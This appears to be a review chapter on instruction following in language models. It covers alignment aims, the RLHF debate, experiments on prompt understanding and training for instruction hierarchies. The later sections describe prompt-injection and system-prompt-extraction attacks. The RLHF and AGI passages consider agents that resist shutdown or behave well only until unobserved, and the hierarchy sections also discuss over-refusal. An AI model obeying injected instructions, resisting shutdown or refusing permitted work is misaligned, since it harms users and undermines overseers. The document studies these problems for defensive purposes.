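Before these models existed, philosophers had questioned whether following instructions was the right aim. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, writing at the AI company DeepMind, separated six aims that people often treated as the same.

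| Aim | What the system does | A difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What a person tells it to do | It may take the words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | The person may be misinformed or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People often choose things that are bad for them |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
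| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

The oldest worry about instructions is that they will be followed too literally. Gabriel mentions King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. He also mentions a program trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel calls the difference between what people say and what they mean the instruction-intention gap. He thought that closing it might require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture that gives words their implied meanings.

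By these definitions, InstructGPT was not really trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues aimed to satisfy users' intentions and measured success by labellers' preferences, so their work combined three of Gabriel's aims under the name "instruction following". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that efforts to align language models still relied heavily on preferences, although researchers increasingly agreed that people's choices alone were a poor guide to what benefits them.

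Gabriel accepted that people should have considerable scope to direct AI by expressing their intentions, but saw two limits to this approach. A system that works much faster than people can't wait for continuous direction, so it needs to make sound decisions in situations that nobody gave instructions for. A person may also give a clear order to do something terrible. Gabriel preferred principles that combine a person's direction with fixed constraints. In Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, a robot must obey orders unless doing so would harm a human being.

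In a less noticed part of the paper, Gabriel considered whether such limits would hold. Some moral theories treat rights as constraints, which forbid doing certain things to a person however much good would result. Gabriel warned that it might be hard to guarantee that a system that learns and acts by maximising a reward would respect rights. The most promising method at the time required designers to specify the constraints completely in advance, and the trained system tended to respect them only approximately. The argument concerned reinforcement learning in general, and Gabriel had no language models to test it on. But it applies directly to the rule about photos from 2019, because the agent's task gives it a reason to break the rule.

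### What optimists and sceptics took from RLHF

The day after Karpathy's tweet, Christiano (2023) defended his work on human feedback at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. The method turned out to work, and he thought it had fixed the kind of basic problems that all models have after their original training. He also argued that building such systems is the best way to find out which predictions about their dangers are right.

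He was not optimistic about every rule in every situation. He had always expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well only until it could get away with something else. The research he still wanted included studies of situations that developers can't train for and of failures that are rare relative to the size of the training data. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests probably wouldn't appear among InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, but a product with millions of users would produce it every day.

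Some critics objected that RLHF covers up problems, because it trains a model out of behaviour that looks bad and leaves alone whatever looks fine but isn't. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but said that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the problem. He also thought that companies would fix the visible faults some other way if RLHF did not exist.

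In the comments, people disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. One critic gave RLHF most of the credit and therefore blamed it for speeding up a dangerous race between companies. Christiano thought that a convenient chat window, easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become mattered more. The critic later cited the wild behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without RLHF, but this depended on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter argued that average results on tame test questions may not predict what happens when people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. That concern applies to nearly all the evidence from 2021 and 2022, including InstructGPT's win rates.

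*Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about a model that OpenAI had trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever the prompt, the model wrote about a wedding party, because that was the most positive subject it had found. This extreme case illustrates how a strong enough reward in training can make the prompt irrelevant.

There was also a deeper disagreement about what good behaviour proves. Some sceptics had never expected weak systems to be disobedient. They think obedience gets easier to produce as AI improves, until a system is strong enough to take power and no longer needs to cooperate, so they don't count a helpful chatbot as evidence against the danger. More optimistic researchers answer that this argument makes sense only if today's models obey as part of a long-term plan, and they see no sign of one. Both sides accept that the models mostly do what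 people ask, but they disagree about whether this will last. The InstructGPT experiments could not settle that question.

### Instruction-following as the aim for advanced AI

Others thought that obedience might be the safest thing to build into a much more powerful system. Herd (2024) argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that developers should make following a person's instructions the central goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that they would probably try this anyway. He used AGI to mean AI that pursues goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning on its own. Companies also have a commercial reason to make AGI follow instructions, since most customers want help with their own plans and would not pay for a service that put humanity's interests first.

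His model is a good employee, who does what the boss means and checks before doing anything important. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, the employee won't get them by taking sales from another. Even an employee who is certain the boss needs a holiday won't book one without asking.

Herd saw several advantages in having AI follow instructions rather than building in human values. Nobody would have to settle what is right before switching the system on, and people could tell it to stop. They could also use a partly reliable system to help them improve it, by telling it to be honest, asking how it would interpret various commands, and retraining it when they didn't like the answers. This depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to keep asking, and on the system already doing roughly what they say, since it has to follow the instruction to be honest.

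To support the plan, he estimated that current models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. He recognised that acting on an instruction is a separate problem from understanding it, and that a system might follow some instructions and not others. He warned that, in the worst case, an AGI might kill the person who gave it an instruction so that nobody could interrupt its work.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd had become less confident that the plan was easy and more confident that companies would try it. He considered disobedience rare in current models, since a company would probably not release a model that often ignored its users. But he thought even one failure in a thousand would be far too many for a system that has to be safe. If an agent takes a thousand steps, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking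 a rule, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of breaking the rule at least once. Herd hoped agents with built-in checks on their own work might catch some of these failures.

He also worried about conflicts between an instruction and the task. Developers mostly train models to complete the last task they were given. Suppose a very capable agent's highest goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, the coffee won't arrive, so the agent has a reason to prevent both. Herd proposed a ranked list of standing instructions, in which shutting down when told to comes first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the current instruction third.

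Herd admitted that this feels like a clumsy hack, though he noted that current models are fairly good at ranking several goals. But the list is itself a set of written instructions, and the model has to follow it even when it gets in the way of the task. If models can't be relied on to follow a rule in that situation, a rule about which rules come first won't help much unless developers also train the model to respect the ranking.

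Another open problem was whose instructions the system should follow. A developer would have to decide what happens when the person in charge is missing, when several people disagree, or when someone pretends to be in charge. Training that puts more weight on obedience could make a system more likely to obey strangers who know how to jailbreak it. Companies also train models to do more than follow instructions, such as refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd thought it would be difficult to predict which of these aims would take priority in a system that can think about its own goals and remember its conclusions.

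One commenter on the 2025 post argued that as AI becomes more capable, people will find many more ways to ask for something harmful, sometimes without realising it, and no system prompt can list them all. The commenter wanted models to weigh for themselves the consequences for other people, which requires good values as well as obedience. Herd agreed that developers might end up mixing the two, but he expected them to keep instructions dominant, because a system that acts on its own idea of what is right may not stop when someone tells it to.

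## Did the models learn what instructions mean, or something narrower?

An agent can only keep a rule if it understands what the rule means. FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT all did far better on written requests after tuning, but this did not prove that they understood their instructions, and Sanh and colleagues had declined to claim that T0 did. Albert Webson, who had helped build T0, and Ellie Pavlick tested models' understanding by giving them wrong instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), they reported that the models often did just as well with these as with correct ones.

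Other researchers followed with related experiments up to 2024. The models they used are now old, so the results mainly explain what early instruction tuning did and are weaker evidence about the assistants of 2026.

### Nonsense instructions

Suppose you show someone two sentences, the first reporting that nobody has yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and the second reporting that somebody has. If you only ask for a 0 or a 1 and reward correct answers, they will need many tries to work out what you want. If you ask whether the second sentence must be true given the first, they can answer at once. Researchers commonly assumed that prompts help models in the same way. If so, a wrong instruction should help much less than a right one.

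Webson and Pavlick tested this on natural language inference, which T0's developers had left out of its tuning. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories before running the tests, so that they could not pick the ones that suited their argument. In the examples below, P is the premise and H is the hypothesis.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | P Are we justified in saying that "H"? |
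| Moderately misleading | P Can that be paraphrased as: "H"? |
| Extremely misleading | P Is this a sports news? H |
| Irrelevant | P If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "H"? |
| Empty | P H |

The correct answer was "yes" if the hypothesis followed from the premise and "no" if it didn't, whatever the template. The researchers trained most of the models on 4 to 256 solved examples, all in the same template. OpenAI's quotas severely limited the fine-tuning of GPT-3, so the researchers put 16 examples in its prompt instead.

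All eight models that had examples to learn from, ranging from 235 million to 175 billion parameters, learned as fast from the irrelevant sentence about bonito flakes as from a proper instruction. Misleading templates showed no clear pattern. T0 did worse with the extremely misleading ones than with the moderately misleading ones, while two of the other models did worse with the moderate ones. Only the empty templates reliably hurt performance, and seven of the eight models did significantly worse with them than with proper instructions.

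These comparisons are a little unfair to the models. A person who practised on 256 examples would also notice that the answers had nothing to do with sports news and would start ignoring the question. Webson and Pavlick therefore looked at the speed of learning, because a misled person should at least need more examples to learn the task.

Tests without any examples avoid the problem. Most models, including GPT-3, did barely better than chance in these tests, so only the T0 family's results were very informative. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did better with proper instructions than with everything except the moderately misleading templates. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, was the only model in the study that did significantly better with proper instructions than with each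 of the other four categories.

But T0++ still did suspiciously well with some bad prompts. It scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same score as with "Are we justified in saying" the hypothesis. All the sentences in this dataset are grammatical, so a model that was checking grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ must have been judging inference, a task that the prompt never mentioned.

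A good score on a misleading prompt counts against understanding, because if the model gets 78% whichever question it receives, its 78% on the right question is no evidence that it used the question's meaning. A user who wanted a grammar check would have received confident answers to a different question. Webson and Pavlick warned that such an "illusion of instruction following" could be worse for ordinary users than having no instructions.

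The researchers considered two objections. One was that the models might have ignored the prompts, but then empty templates would have worked as well as the others. The other was that the models might have relied on shortcuts, such as shared words, instead of reasoning about inference, but they did reasonably well on a dataset built to catch such shortcuts. The researchers also admitted that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, since a person may understand an instruction and disregard it.

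The answer words mattered more than the instruction. The researchers tried 13 pairs of answer words, including "cat" for yes and "dog" for no, and the models had to learn from examples what each word stood for. T0 learned much faster with an irrelevant question (whether the paragraph starts with "the") answered "yes" or "no" than with a proper instruction answered "cat" or "dog". When "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, the median accuracy of the smallest model, ALBERT, was 22.2 points lower after 32 examples. So the models were sensitive to what "yes" and "no" mean, but they seem to have relied on a fixed association that new examples overcame only slowly. Even "agree" and "disagree" took far longer to learn than "yes" and "no".

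### Why did FLAN need its instructions?

Wei and colleagues had found that FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks when they trained it on inputs without instructions. Both results can be true, even though they look like opposites.

FLAN's researchers tested removing instructions, but they never tried replacing them with wrong or irrelevant ones, which is a different test. Webson and Pavlick's empty templates are the closest match to FLAN's bare inputs, and models did badly with both.

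FLAN also had dozens of tasks to keep apart. "The dog runs." could be a sentence to translate, continue or classify, and without an instruction a model has to guess. The models in Webson and Pavlick's training experiments were trained on one task at a time, so the template didn't have to identify the task. FLAN's experiment therefore shows that a model trained on many tasks needs some text to tell them apart, but not how much of that text's meaning the model uses. Dataset names alone closed about half of the gap between no instructions and full instructions, although a name like "WMT'14 to French" barely describes a task.

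That doesn't quite explain the grammar prompt, where T0++ had no examples and had to identify the task from the prompt alone. Possibly the presence of two sentences and a yes-or-no question led the model to compare the sentences' meanings, and the question's wording wasn't enough to change that.

### Wrong examples and missing definitions

Solved examples worked in a similar way. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the answers with random ones, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Random answers lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still usually did better with these examples than with none.

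Other changes lowered scores more. With the usual way of scoring answers, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. Examples with only texts or only labels worked no better than no examples, and sometimes worse. The examples apparently showed the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. The models had already learned in their original training that enthusiastic reviews are positive. This supports Reynolds and McDonell's idea that prompts locate abilities a model already has. Min and colleagues suspected that the same was true of instructions.

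Random answers are a mild test, though, because with two labels half of them are right by chance. When every answer in the examples was wrong, one model lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversed labels lowered scores substantially. The models did use the pairing of texts and answers, but much less than people had assumed. One of the six models, MetaICL, had already been trained on many tasks with examples in its prompts, and random answers lowered its score by less than one point. Its training seems to have made it rely even less on whether the examples were right.

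Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on a version of Super-NaturalInstructions with reduced task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of allowed labels, and for writing tasks they removed the definition entirely. On unseen tasks, the model did almost as well as one tuned and tested with the full definitions. In another experiment, they gave the model examples with wrong answers during tuning. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and only a slight one with 200.

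Before instruction tuning, T5 produced an allowed label only 27% of the time and got 12.8% of classification items right. After tuning on a single training item per task, it produced an allowed label 97% of the time and its accuracy rose to 43%. A program that picks one of the allowed labels at random scored 42.6%, so nearly all of this gain could have come from learning to answer with one of the labels. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, so it did learn something beyond the format.

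Their check also helps explain T0's poor result on Super-NaturalInstructions. On classification items, T0 produced an allowed label only 65% of the time and scored 34%, worse than guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed labels, its score rose to 51%, above the 47% of their own small model under the same restriction. T0's low classification score was therefore mostly due to answers in the wrong form. It remained far behind on writing tasks.

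The prompts with missing definitions still included two solved examples, and a model can often work out a task from two examples. The experiment therefore shows only that definitions added little when examples were present, not that the model could have done the task without either.

### How much data does it take?

If tuning mainly draws on abilities a model already has, it shouldn't need much data or very good data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own tuning data, starting from 175 human-written tasks. At each step they gave GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool and had it continue the list. At first all eight were human-written, and later two were GPT-3's own. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction, and a program removed near-duplicates, which left 52,445 instructions.

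In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on unseen Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 ROUGE-L. An early InstructGPT, which had learned from demonstrations written by people, scored 40.8. (GPT-3's higher score in the earlier Super-NaturalInstructions comparison came from prompts with two examples; here it had only the definition.)

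Before tuning, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should have. Apart from the 175 starting tasks, it was tuned on its own output, so it can hardly have gained much knowledge from the process. Its improvement is therefore some of the best evidence that the ability to follow instructions was already there.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, applied the method to a smaller model. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a later relative of InstructGPT, to write 52,000 demonstrations, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This was a small test by the model's own developers, who also found that Alpaca often made things up. For instance,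 it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which was true only until 1974.

Alpaca seems to have used its instructions more than T5 did. Kung and Peng tested it on writing tasks with one solved example in the prompt, and its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they left out the task definition. On classification it lost only 3.4 points. The comparison with T5 isn't exact, because Alpaca hadn't been trained on prompts without definitions. When they tuned it further without definitions, it scored only about three points below a version tuned with them.

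In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, taken mostly from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

Crowd workers compared the models' answers to 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so careful selection seems to have mattered more than quantity.

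Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA, which had learned the response format from a thousand examples, on 20 requests unlike those in its training, including writing a stand-up routine and ordering a pizza. They judged that four answers failed, compared with 6 of 50 in a more ordinary sample. Twenty prompts are too few to show much more than that its performance didn't collapse. LIMA was less good at refusing. After training with 13 examples of refusals, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Dependable refusal evidently takes more than 13 examples.

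### Copying the style of ChatGPT

Win rates like these depend on what the judges notice. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The researchers were impressed at first, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The results were different on tests with right and wrong answers. On factual questions about things covered in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 17% before the tuning to 10% after it, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

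The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model did so only 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, 83%. Tuning also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

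This is a problem for Alpaca's 90-to-89 result and for the comparisons with LIMA, which also relied on preference judgements. But Gudibande and colleagues agree that the tuned models followed instructions far better than the untuned ones and stayed on task. They conclude that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already has, and that developers who want a model that knows more need a better base model.

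Tuning can raise scores on hard tasks when the data target them. With 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17% to 22%. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models tuned on 1,000 examples of either school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The specialised models did far better on their own tasks. So teaching a chat format alone leaves a good deal of ability unused or unlearned, though we can't tell from the scores which.

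### Following instructions after training on poems

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, by John Hewitt and three colleagues at Stanford University, tests how little tuning can contain and still work. The researchers first trained a model on only the answers from LIMA's data, without the instructions. A model trained this way learns what an assistant's replies look like, but gets no information about which reply belongs to which request. They also trained models on a single kind of task. An automatic judge then compared each model with an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model, Llama-2-7B. A model of equal quality would win half the time.

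| Training | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| LIMA's answers without the instructions | 43.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| None, but with three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

The model trained on poems could still answer in ordinary prose. When asked how US states got their names, it explained that most come from geographical features or early settlers. The mathematics model also answered general questions, though it tended to finish with the marker that precedes the final answer in its training data. Only the chess model failed, writing chess moves in reply to almost everything.

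To explain this, the researchers measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to an answer to a different instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. So the base model already connected requests with suitable answers, but it rarely wrote them. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, for example, it may give a tiramisu recipe a much higher probability than a travel plan, but give another request, such as one for a cake recipe, a higher probability than either. Training on answers of almost any kind makes the model less likely to write another request, and its most likely output is then often the right answer.

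The three rules make the point without any training. At each step, a small program changes the base model's probability for the next token w after the text x:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules make it gradually more likely that the answer ends, penalise tokens it has already used, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. For example, they lower "I" and "should", with which the base model often began a mistaken refusal. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks. Any connection between the request and the answer has to come from the base model.

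With a win rate of 24.4%, the models still lost about three times out of four, and they were small models judged by a program. But the researchers point out a practical consequence. A company that tunes a model only to write recipes has probably built a general assistant, though it may assume the model only writes recipes, and it should test the model for safety as a general assistant.

### What each reading predicts

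Instruction tuning may bring out an ability that the base model already has, or it may teach a format and a set of habits, such as choosing from the listed options, writing a tidy list and stopping. LIMA's hypothesis more or less combines these two readings, since a habit of answering may be all it takes to bring the ability out. The two readings lead to different predictions about how a model will handle unfamiliar instructions.

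Suppose the shop that sorts its customers' emails tells a model to label every complaint "order" and every order "complaint". If tuning brings out an existing ability, success depends mainly on whether the base model can handle such a swap, so better base models should do better even with the same tuning data. If tuning mostly teaches habits, the model will tend to use the usual labels, correctly formatted, and the remedy would be to train it on many more odd instructions.

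The evidence that the ability existed before instruction tuning is strong, but it comes mostly from ordinary requests. A model tuned only on poems had still seen recipes in its original training on web text, and the same is largely true of LIMA's pizza order. Models did worse in experiments where the right response differed from the usual one. T0++ judged inference when asked about grammar, and other models were slow to learn that "no" could mean yes.

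Early tuned models probably drew on a real connection between requests and answers that they had learned from text, but they used it less reliably when an instruction called for a departure from the usual response. The results for T0++ and Alpaca suggest that more varied tuning helped. Many of the rules people write for assistants call for such departures, since there is no need to forbid what the model was already unlikely to do.

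These experiments are harder to repeat on newer models, because developers increasingly include instructions and answers in the original training, which makes it difficult to say what later tuning added. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* therefore repeated its main tests on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such examples, and got similar results. Webson and Pavlick's grammar question still works as a test, because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

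## How are models trained to decide whose instructions prevail?

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains a request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model trained to follow written instructions may well follow this one, because it receives the email and the user's request in the same sequence of tokens. Early instruction tuning mostly trained models to carry out instructions, with very little practice at reading one without acting on it.

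### Prompt injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed how text processed by products that used GPT-3 could override their instructions. He asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the translation request and write a joke phrase instead. GPT-3 wrote the joke phrase. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them.

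A day after the first example, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building products that joined a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed, so any user could add new instructions. That same week, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People got it to reveal its instructions and to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

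Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison wanted a language model with the same two inputs. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the instruction and the text, but injections in the text field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that this separation looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build with current language models. Asking a second model to look for injections doesn't solve the problem either, because it has to read the same text and the same injection can work on it too. Willison (2022) wrote in a follow-up post, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

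### Ranking the messages

OpenAI tried to solve the problem through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared language models to an operating system without privilege levels. On an ordinary computer, only the core of the operating system has full access to the machine, and other programs must go through it to get what they need. Language models instead treated every instruction as if it came from the core.

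Their instruction hierarchy ranks messages by source. System messages, which in their scheme come from the application's developer, outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs such as web pages. They distinguish direct prompt injections, which the user types, from indirect ones, which arrive through a tool, like the email about the inbox.

A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. If the system message makes the model a car salesman and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish, because this fits the salesman's job. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. They call an instruction misaligned if it contradicts the system message, as when the user tells the car salesman to become a gardening helper, or if it has nothing to do with the job, as when the user asks for an explanation of the Navier–Stokes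 equation. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can, and refuse where it can't proceed without them.

The researchers used language models to write the training examples. For aligned instructions, they started with a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and had one model split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They put the pieces into messages with different priority and trained the target model to answer as if it had received the whole request.

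For misaligned instructions, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen them. Let S be the system message, U the harmless part of the conversation and I the injected instruction. The researchers take an answer y that suits S and U alone, and training minimises

−log p(y | S, U, I)

The training prompt includes the injected text, but the model learns to give the answer that would have been right without it. If no such answer exists, for instance because the user's whole message is an order to become a chatbot without rules, the model learns to refuse.

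Tasks such as translation need different treatment, because any instruction in the text is part of what the model has to translate. Wallace and colleagues gave the model an extra system message telling it to treat instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the model followed those instructions anyway, then trained it on the remaining answers without the extra message. This is context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had used to do without their long prompt. For web pages, Wallace and colleagues trained another model to write injected instructions that confused the first one. In this version of the hierarchy, the model was meant to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

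The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all the main tests, with the largest gain, 63%, in protecting the system message from users who try to extract it. Gains reached 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Scores on general tests such as TriviaQA and LAMBADA stayed about the same.

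A model could resist all these attacks by never following anything below the system message. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested harmless requests, and on most of these tests the model did nearly as well as the comparison version. It did worse on two tests, one with innocent questions about the system message and one with harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers had picked these cases because they expected trouble there, and they thought ordinary users would notice little difference.

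They also tried explaining the ranking in the system message, with a numbered priority for each source, but training worked far better. They acknowledged that the trained model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. Their tests used attacks collected or written in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the model's weak points.

### French or English?

Instructions can conflict even when nobody is attacking the assistant. For example, a language school's developer might write "Answer in French", and a student might write, "Please answer in English. When does the next course start?" The assistant can't follow both instructions.

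Two years after the first paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, stated OpenAI's ranking as a rule about sets of answers. OpenAI had by then added a separate rank for developers, so the order was system, developer, user, tool, with the system message now belonging to OpenAI. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Starting from the top, the rule is

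Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any answers, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The student's message goes through it like this:

| Source | Instruction | Answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| System | None about language | All |
| Developer | Answer in French | Answers in French |
| User | Answer in English | Answers in French, since no answer is in both sets |
| User | Say when the next course starts | Answers in French that give the date |

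The last two rows come from one message, but the rule works only if the model treats them separately. If the student's message counted as a single constraint, no answer in French could satisfy it, and the model would ignore the question about the course along with the request for English. Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the instructions that conflict. If the developer had not mentioned language, the request for English would have been aligned, and the student would have got an answer in English.

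In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this conflict and five others, which concerned capital letters, length in words, number of sentences, which words to use, and how often to use them. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and put one constraint in the system message and its opposite in the user's message. They also ran each test with the two constraints swapped, for 1,200 tests in all. A program checked the answers. In a variant, the system message also included the sentence "You must always follow this constraint."

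| Model | Keeps a single constraint, no conflict | Follows the system message in a conflict | The same, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Geng and colleagues tested every pair both ways round, so a model that ignored the roles and always wrote English would follow the system message in half of the language tests. Without the added sentence, none of the six models reached 50% overall. The models strongly favoured certain constraints, whichever message contained them. A developer whose rule happens to match one of these preferences may conclude that the system message works.

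The figures make the models look a little worse than they are. An answer in French with an English translation counts as following neither message, so a low score doesn't mean that the user won every other time. "At least 10 sentences" could also be read as a default that a user may change. But the added sentence removes most of that doubt, and even with it, only GPT-4o followed the system message more than half the time. When the wording was longer and more natural, GPT-4o fell to 40.7% with the added sentence, while Claude rose to 47.5%.

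The models seldom pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of its answers, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4o, 2.7% for Claude and 0.1% for Qwen. In the answers where Llama-70B mentioned it, the model followed the user more often than the system message. GPT-4o almost never followed the user's constraint alone after mentioning the contradiction, but more than half of those answers satisfied neither the user's constraint nor the system message's.

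### Rules that a program can check

OpenAI has changed how it trains the ranking since it made these older models. Guo and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning but saw several ways it could go wrong. A model may break the developer's rule because the task is too hard for it, and training then corrects the wrong fault. If another model judges the answers, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. It can also easily score well by refusing everything suspicious.

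So the researchers made the tasks very simple. Each task has a high-ranking message, a gap for a lower-ranking one, and a short Python program that checks the answer whatever fills the gap. The high-ranking message might require the word "kiwi" in every answer, forbid emoji or ask for output in JSON, a standard data format. A language model wrote the tasks, along with sample answers that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the tasks whose programs sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

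One of their sample conversations shows why it is useful to check answers with a program. The system message bans the word "pixel", and the user asks for its definition. The answer explains "picture element" fairly well and at some length, but then mentions that screens have a density in "pixels per inch". A human judge could easily miss that, but a program that searches for the letters "pixel" will find it.

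During training, an attacking model writes a message to fill the gap, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result until it runs out of allotted tries. The attacks get harder as the model being trained improves. The program then scores several answers to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the good ones more likely. The reward depends on whether the model keeps the constraint, rather than on labellers' preferences as in InstructGPT.

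Some tasks exist only to discourage models from refusing permitted requests. In one, the system message contains a password and a note that it isn't confidential. The attacking model phrases a permitted request so that it looks forbidden, and the model being trained fails if it refuses.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Two of the tests in the table, RealGuardrails and System IFEval, come from *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), by Norman Mu and three colleagues. Both present conflicts between system messages and user messages. Higher scores are better on every test.

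| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 88% | 95% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 82% | 89% |
| System IFEval | 92% | 96% |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
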